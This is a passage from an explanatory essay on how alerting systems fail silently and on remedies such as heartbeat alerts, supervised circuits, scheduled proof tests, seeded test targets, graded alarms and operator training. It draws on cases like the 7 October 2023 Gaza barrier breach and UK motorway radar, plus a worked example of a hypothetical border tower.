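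### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel finished a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in 2021, with a high fence, underground sensors, radar, cameras and remotely controlled guns. Young conscripts watched the camera feeds from nearby bases, so the surveillance was not fully automated.

Hamas began its attack on the morning of 7 October 2023 by targeting the surveillance system. Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley reported in the New York Times three days later that drones had struck the communication towers that carried the system's signals. Soldiers in the control rooms then received no alarms as attackers broke through the fence, and they could not see the breaches on video.

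Soldiers soon knew the signals had been lost, because their screens had gone dark and rockets were falling. Some observers had already seen the attackers and reported them by radio. The army's earlier decisions did more damage than the loss of signals. According to Bergman and Kingsley, commanders trusted the barrier so much that they had moved troops elsewhere, including to the West Bank. When the alarms stopped, too few soldiers were close enough to take over.

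Commanders also discounted warnings from people. Alice Cuddy of the BBC reported in January 2024 that observers had spent months describing what looked like rehearsals for raids and hostage-taking. The Israeli military's own inquiries, summarised in February 2025, concluded that the army had misjudged Hamas's intentions and abilities for years. On the night before the attack, officers noticed several unusual signs but found a harmless explanation for them, much as FirstEnergy's operators did with the phone calls they received.

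The attack is therefore weak evidence that silent alerts deceive operators, but stronger evidence that a long quiet period can mislead their organisations. The observers were alert and often right, but their commanders had come to treat years without a large breach as a sign that the barrier and the intelligence services would give enough warning of one. The system's record against smaller incidents was also a poor guide to how it would perform that morning, because an enemy who studies a system can choose to attack when and where it is weakest.

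### Stopped vehicles on English motorways

Some English motorways have no permanent hard shoulder, so a driver who breaks down may have to stop in a lane with traffic approaching. Roadside radar scans for stationary vehicles and alerts a control room. An operator can then check a camera, close the lane with an overhead sign and send help. Operators have many miles of road to cover, so until the alert comes they have little reason to look at the stretch where the vehicle has stopped.

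National Highways, the government company that runs the network, required the radar to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, so a system that met the specification could still miss one in five. In December 2022 the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, published detection rates in its first annual assessment of safety on the network and found that the radar fell short of the requirement. National Highways then worked to improve the radar, and a year later the regulator reported better performance.

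Calculating those rates required knowing about stopped vehicles that the radar had not reported. Missed cases are easier to discover on a motorway than in a desert. A stopped car stays in place, other drivers see it, and the people inside usually have a phone and good reason to call for help. Someone crossing the border unlawfully may be trying to avoid notice, and may have no phone signal by the time they need help.

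The regulator could also hold the company to a specific number. CBP, by contrast, has published neither a required nor a measured detection rate for its towers, so a tower could count as working normally whether it misses a tenth of the people in view or half of them.

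## Making silence mean something

Engineers can make it easier to tell a broken alerting system from a working one with nothing to report by having the working system send a signal all the time, or by giving it a known event to detect. Other remedies are meant to keep operators looking at the raw data. Each remedy exposes some silent failures but not others, and each takes up someone's attention.

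### Heartbeats and supervised circuits

Software companies often produce a heartbeat with an alert that is always on. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes how this works in Prometheus, a widely used program that collects measurements from computers and raises alerts:

1. Engineers write an alert rule whose condition is always true.
2. The alert travels along the same route as a real one and goes out to an external service every few minutes.
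3. If an alert is overdue, the external service notifies the engineers by a separate route.

Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a troubleshooting page for engineers, lists wrong settings, bad login credentials and firewalls among the causes of a missing alert. A test alarm of this kind would probably have revealed FirstEnergy's stalled alarm software within minutes.

The external service is essential because operators would otherwise have to notice a missing heartbeat themselves. That would give them one more easily missed signal to watch, like the letters DR that the Royal Majesty's officers never read.

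Fire alarms use an electrical version. In a conventional system, a resistor at the far end of the wiring lets a small current flow all the time. When a smoke detector goes off, it short-circuits the wires, and the control panel treats the higher current as a fire. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the panel shows a "trouble" signal, so a broken wire isn't mistaken for the absence of a fire.

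*A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics*, from the US National Fire Protection Association, also describes a "supervisory" signal, which shows a problem in other equipment the panel monitors, such as a closed sprinkler valve. A similar signal on Guam could have reminded controllers that someone had restricted the altitude warning.

OSHA's *Employee alarm systems* (2012), a US workplace regulation, requires employers to test alarms with unsupervised circuits every two months but those with supervised circuits only once a year. These intervals show how much regulators trust supervision, but not how many failures it catches.

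Heartbeats can also cause false alarms. Suppose 800 border towers each send one every five minutes, and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. If a single missing heartbeat triggered an alert, the agency would get about 230 false alerts a day. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row would reduce that to about 84 a year and delay alerts about real failures by only five minutes. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the number of false alerts after two misses would be higher.

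### Alerts that can never fire

A heartbeat shows that the channel works, but not that the detector would recognise an event. *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives an example. Cloudflare uses Prometheus rules to check repeatedly whether any data meets a condition, such as a server returning errors. If an engineer adds an extra "s" to the name of a measurement, the rule finds no data, and Prometheus responds as it would if there were no errors. The heartbeat keeps arriving even though the rule can never fire.

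A rule that used to work can fail in the same way when a software update renames the measurement it uses. Cloudflare says this has happened to it a few times. Testing the rule when it is new does not prevent this. *Watching the Watchers* (Spain, 2021) describes engineers who recreate faults to confirm that their alerts fire, and then discover months later that the job supplying the data has stopped running.

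Cloudflare built a tool that regularly runs every rule against live data and reports those whose measurements do not exist. VictoriaMetrics' *Never-firing alerts* describes a simpler check in the company's monitoring software, which counts the data series a rule finds before applying its condition. A count of zero suggests that the rule has no data to evaluate. The check found misconfigured rules at VictoriaMetrics, but it also flagged some sound ones whose data existed only during a fault. Both companies describe their own products, and neither says how many broken alerts it found.

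A border tower could similarly record how many moving objects its software examined each hour. A count of 300 with no alerts would show that the software was at least processing images, while a count of zero on a windy day could mean that something was covering the lens. But the count would still look normal if the software misclassified a group of people as cattle.

### Testing on a schedule

Some failures come to light only when someone tests the system. The theory of how often to test comes from functional safety, a branch of engineering concerned with equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which may sit idle for years before anyone needs them. Let λ be the number of undetected failures per year and T the number of years between tests. As with an agent's checks on a tower, a failure lasts half the interval on average before a test reveals it, so:

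Average share of time failed ≈ λT/2

The table applies this to a system with one undetected failure every five years, so λ is 0.2. The last row assumes a heartbeat could reveal every failure within ten minutes.

| How failures come to light | Share of time failed | Time failed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 10% | 37 days |
| Test every two months | 1.7% | 6 days |
| Monthly test | 0.8% | 3 days |
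| Heartbeat | 0.0004% | 2 minutes |

The approximation works when failures are rare compared with tests. For yearly tests, the exact figure is about 9.4%. The approximation also assumes that repairs take no time and that a test reveals every failure.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses an invented valve to show how much a test helps when it covers only some of the possible failures. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures per year, and the plant shuts down every four years to test it fully. With only that test, the valve is in a failed state 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which can reveal failures that occur at a rate of 0.009 per year, cuts this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because the other failures can still go undetected for up to four years.

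The same applies to the system in the table. Suppose the monthly test can reveal only three-quarters of its failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every four years. The system would then be in a failed state about 10.6% of the time instead of 0.8%, and nearly all of that time would come from hidden failures, during which the monthly tests would keep passing.

Some gaps in testing are hard to close. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that testing would destroy some components and that testing others would endanger workers. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, note that a failure the test cannot reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless a real event exposes it or engineers fully renew the system. At the border, an agent could walk past a tower to test it but could not safely lie in the desert heat for hours to test whether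 it detects people who have collapsed. A heated dummy might be a reasonable substitute.

Varying the test also helps. If an alarm has several triggers, OSHA's rule bars employers from using the same one in two tests in a row.

HSE limits the formula to systems needed no more than once a year, and says tests should be much more frequent than real events, so that a test finds a failure before a real event does. A busy tower meets neither condition. If one person crosses in front of it each day and agents test it monthly, an average of about 15 people will cross between a breakdown and the test that reveals it.

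### When tests become routine

Most tests of a reliable system pass. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a component with two undetected failures per million hours. With yearly tests, it would pass about 56 times on average before it failed one, so a technician could test it for a whole career without seeing a failure.

This puts the technician in much the same position as an operator watching a quiet alarm. A technician who expects a pass may overlook a weak or delayed response, or complete the form without doing the test. Technicians responsible for many components find failures more often, but still rarely. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that someone testing 25 of these components would find a failure about once every two years, which is about one in 50 tests.

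An inspector can check whether the test works by creating a fault that it should reveal. Under a fire alarm checklist from the North Carolina Department of Administration, a technician disconnects a battery lead and confirms that the panel shows a trouble signal within a minute. Repeating this occasionally, without warning, would show whether the people doing routine tests still notice a failure.

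### Seeded targets

A seeded target is a known test event that someone places among real ones. The best-known example is threat image projection, which airports use to test the screeners who look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. The system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) say that many countries require the method and that airports also use it to identify screeners who perform poorly.

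Unlike a quiet record, seeded targets can measure the miss rate, because the tester knows how many there were. If a system misses a share m of targets, the chance that it detects all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a tower detects all 60 targets, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 targets without a miss. The invented tower, which misses 12% of crossings, would have only about one chance in 2,000 of detecting all 60.

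The calculation is valid only if real events resemble the tests. Suppose 80% of real crossings are easy to detect and the tower misses 1% of them. The other 20% involve darkness, dust or tarpaulins, and the tower misses 56% of those, so its overall miss rate is 12%. If the agency tests it only with people walking in clear daylight, the tower has about a 55% chance of passing all 60 tests. The agency could test each set of conditions separately, but it would need 60 targets for each set.

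In baggage screening, operators can sometimes tell that an image has been seeded. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) warns that visual artefacts in an inserted threat can cue operators. The problem is harder with three-dimensional scanners. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) explains that the inserted object must not pass through anything already in the bag, and that its artefacts must match those around it. A screener who learns to recognise clumsy insertions could score highly without getting better at finding bombs.

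Agencies also have to decide which part of the system to test. Airport screeners detect threats themselves, so projected threats test the screener. At a border tower, software does the detecting, so an agency would have to put the target in front of the camera or insert it into the video before the software analyses it. Tracking the agent's response as well would test the whole process, including whether anyone answers the alert. Agents would need to treat each alert as real at first, but the agency could call them off before they drove out.

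Seeded targets can change how people search as well as measure it. They make targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* cites earlier research that found better vigilance and attention among screeners. Suppose an agency adds 200 test crossings to the invented tower's feeds and suppresses their alerts. An agent who looks at the feed during silence would then find someone in about one period in 43, instead of one in 389.

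But about nine in ten of the people the agent spotted without an alert would be tests, so the agent might start to assume that anyone who appeared without an alert was a test. The agency could guard against this by revealing a test only after the agent has responded, but every response to a test takes attention away from real work.

A test is useful only if someone looks at the results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to send their threat image projection results to a national database, but GAO reported in May 2016 that airports had failed to do so because of incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. GAO found gaps in the data for every year from 2009 to 2014, and TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. The missing reports were also a silent failure, which a central office could have noticed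 by counting how many airports reported each month.

### Finding misses in the record

Seeded targets show how a system handles events that the tester has thought of. To learn how it handles other events, an agency has to find real ones that the system missed.

Someone can check the raw data from randomly chosen silent periods. This can reveal any miss visible in the footage, including kinds nobody expected, but misses are so rare that it takes a lot of work. At the invented tower, one silent period in 389 contains a missed crossing, so a reviewer would have to check about 1,100 periods for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. At a minute each, that would take more than 18 hours.

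The reviewer may also overlook the person, because people often miss targets this rare. Adding known crossings to the footage would show how many the reviewer catches, so the agency could correct its estimate.

A more efficient method is to review the silent periods in which the software came closest to alerting. Under the standard signal detection model, the 700 highest-scoring silent periods of the invented tower would contain about 14 of its 24 misses, while 700 chosen at random would contain about two. But this method finds only misses that scored close to the alert threshold. Someone hidden under a tarpaulin may get the same low score as an empty river, so the agency would still need some random checks.

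An agency can also start with events it learned about by other means and check whether the system recorded them. At the border, these could include rescue calls, chance encounters with patrols, and deaths. Suppose an agency learns, without relying on the invented tower's alerts, of 40 people who walked through the tower's view, and finds that the tower sent alerts for 34 of them. The estimated hit rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. If the tower sent 176 true alerts in total, about 207 people probably crossed (176 divided by 0.85), close to the true figure of 200.

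This works only if the people found by other means are typical of everyone who crosses. A patrol is more likely to meet people in open ground, where the tower also works best, so the estimate could be too high. An estimate based on deaths could be too low, because agents may rescue the people the tower detects. Making a separate estimate from each source would at least show how much they differ.

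Breast screening programmes already do something similar when they count interval cancers. The method takes very little of the operators' attention because other staff can match the records later. But the records must still exist by then, and CBP normally keeps footage from Anduril's towers for only 30 days.

### Graded alerts

A graded system, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, has more than one threshold and indicates how likely an alert is to be true.

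In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alerts in their simulated chemical plant, where 60 people ordered supplies and decided which containers to repair. The ordinary system showed a red light for 68 of every 100 containers. The graded system split the same 68 into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true, and 52 amber warnings, most of which were false. Half the participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

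| | Without raw data | With raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | Repaired 67% | Checked 92%, repaired 1% without checking |
| Graded system: red alarms | Repaired 99% | Checked 37%, repaired 63% without checking |
| Graded system: amber warnings | Repaired 31% | Checked 92%, repaired 1% without checking |

People who could not see the raw data made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system. When the raw data was available, both groups made far fewer errors, and the type of system no longer affected error rates because people could check the alarms. Graded alerts improved performance on the ordering task whether or not people could see the raw data. When they could, the graded system helped because they did not have to check most of the red alarms.

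Graded alerts did not make silence more reliable, because both systems gave a green light at the same threshold and so had the same misses. The grading may free attention for checking the raw data during silence, but Wiczorek and Manzey did not measure whether operators used it that way.

A designer could also divide the absence of an alert into levels of certainty. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues tested a four-stage system that did this, with a more certain and a less certain "no". It improved performance only under a high workload, and the experiment had just four participants.

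A system could also send low-level warnings for some of the periods when it would otherwise stay silent. If the invented tower sent one for each of the 700 highest-scoring silent periods, it would report 14 more crossings, and the chance of a crossing in each remaining silent period would fall from one in 389 to about one in 863. But only one warning in 50 would be true. If each came with a picture that an agent could judge in five seconds, checking all 700 would take about an hour for every 10,000 periods watched, which seems a good use of time. If agents had to drive out to investigate, they would soon ignore the warnings.

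Later research from the same laboratory in Berlin suggests that they would. In a four-stage system, only 18% of the lowest-level warnings were true, and 10 of 14 participants ignored most of them. Participants who used an ordinary alarm with a high threshold overlooked the fewest faulty containers. By the signal detection formulas, that alarm missed about a quarter of the faulty containers, while one with a low threshold missed only about one in 30. But participants answered nearly every alert from the high-threshold alarm and ignored many from the low-threshold one.

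This is a serious argument against adding weak warnings, though it has limits. The participants had no raw data to check, and 30% of the containers were faulty, far more than most real systems would encounter. A border agency that raised its alert threshold would also have to accept that its towers would miss more people and that nobody would come for them.

### Practice with failures and spells of manual control

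The remaining remedies try to change how much operators check, and one way is to let them experience failures during training. In the 2008 fault-finding experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, all 24 participants knew that the aid could be wrong, but those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training checked more. Participants who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

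The result suggests that an agency could train agents with footage of crossings its towers had missed, instead of just telling them that misses occur, though it would first have to find such crossings. Training takes no attention during a shift, but its effect may fade over months without alerts, and the experiment was too short to measure that. The aid in the experiment failed by giving wrong answers, and people may respond differently to one that gives no alert.

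Another approach is to switch the automation off for a while. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reused the flight simulation from the 1993 complacency experiments, in which an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. After 40 minutes, everyone in one group had to monitor the gauges manually for ten minutes before the routine took over again. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. Both groups then detected more of the automation's failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated throughout.

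The benefit lasted into the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, but nobody knows whether it would last through a week of night shifts. Participants also had to do ten minutes of extra work in a 90-minute experiment. An agent with dozens of feeds could not monitor them all by hand, though watching one at a time might be manageable. If the tower's software kept running in the background during these spells, the agency could also compare its alerts with what the agent saw and find some of the events the software missed.

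Working manually from time to time does not always preserve people's habits. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors regularly worked with the detection software switched off, but on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced.
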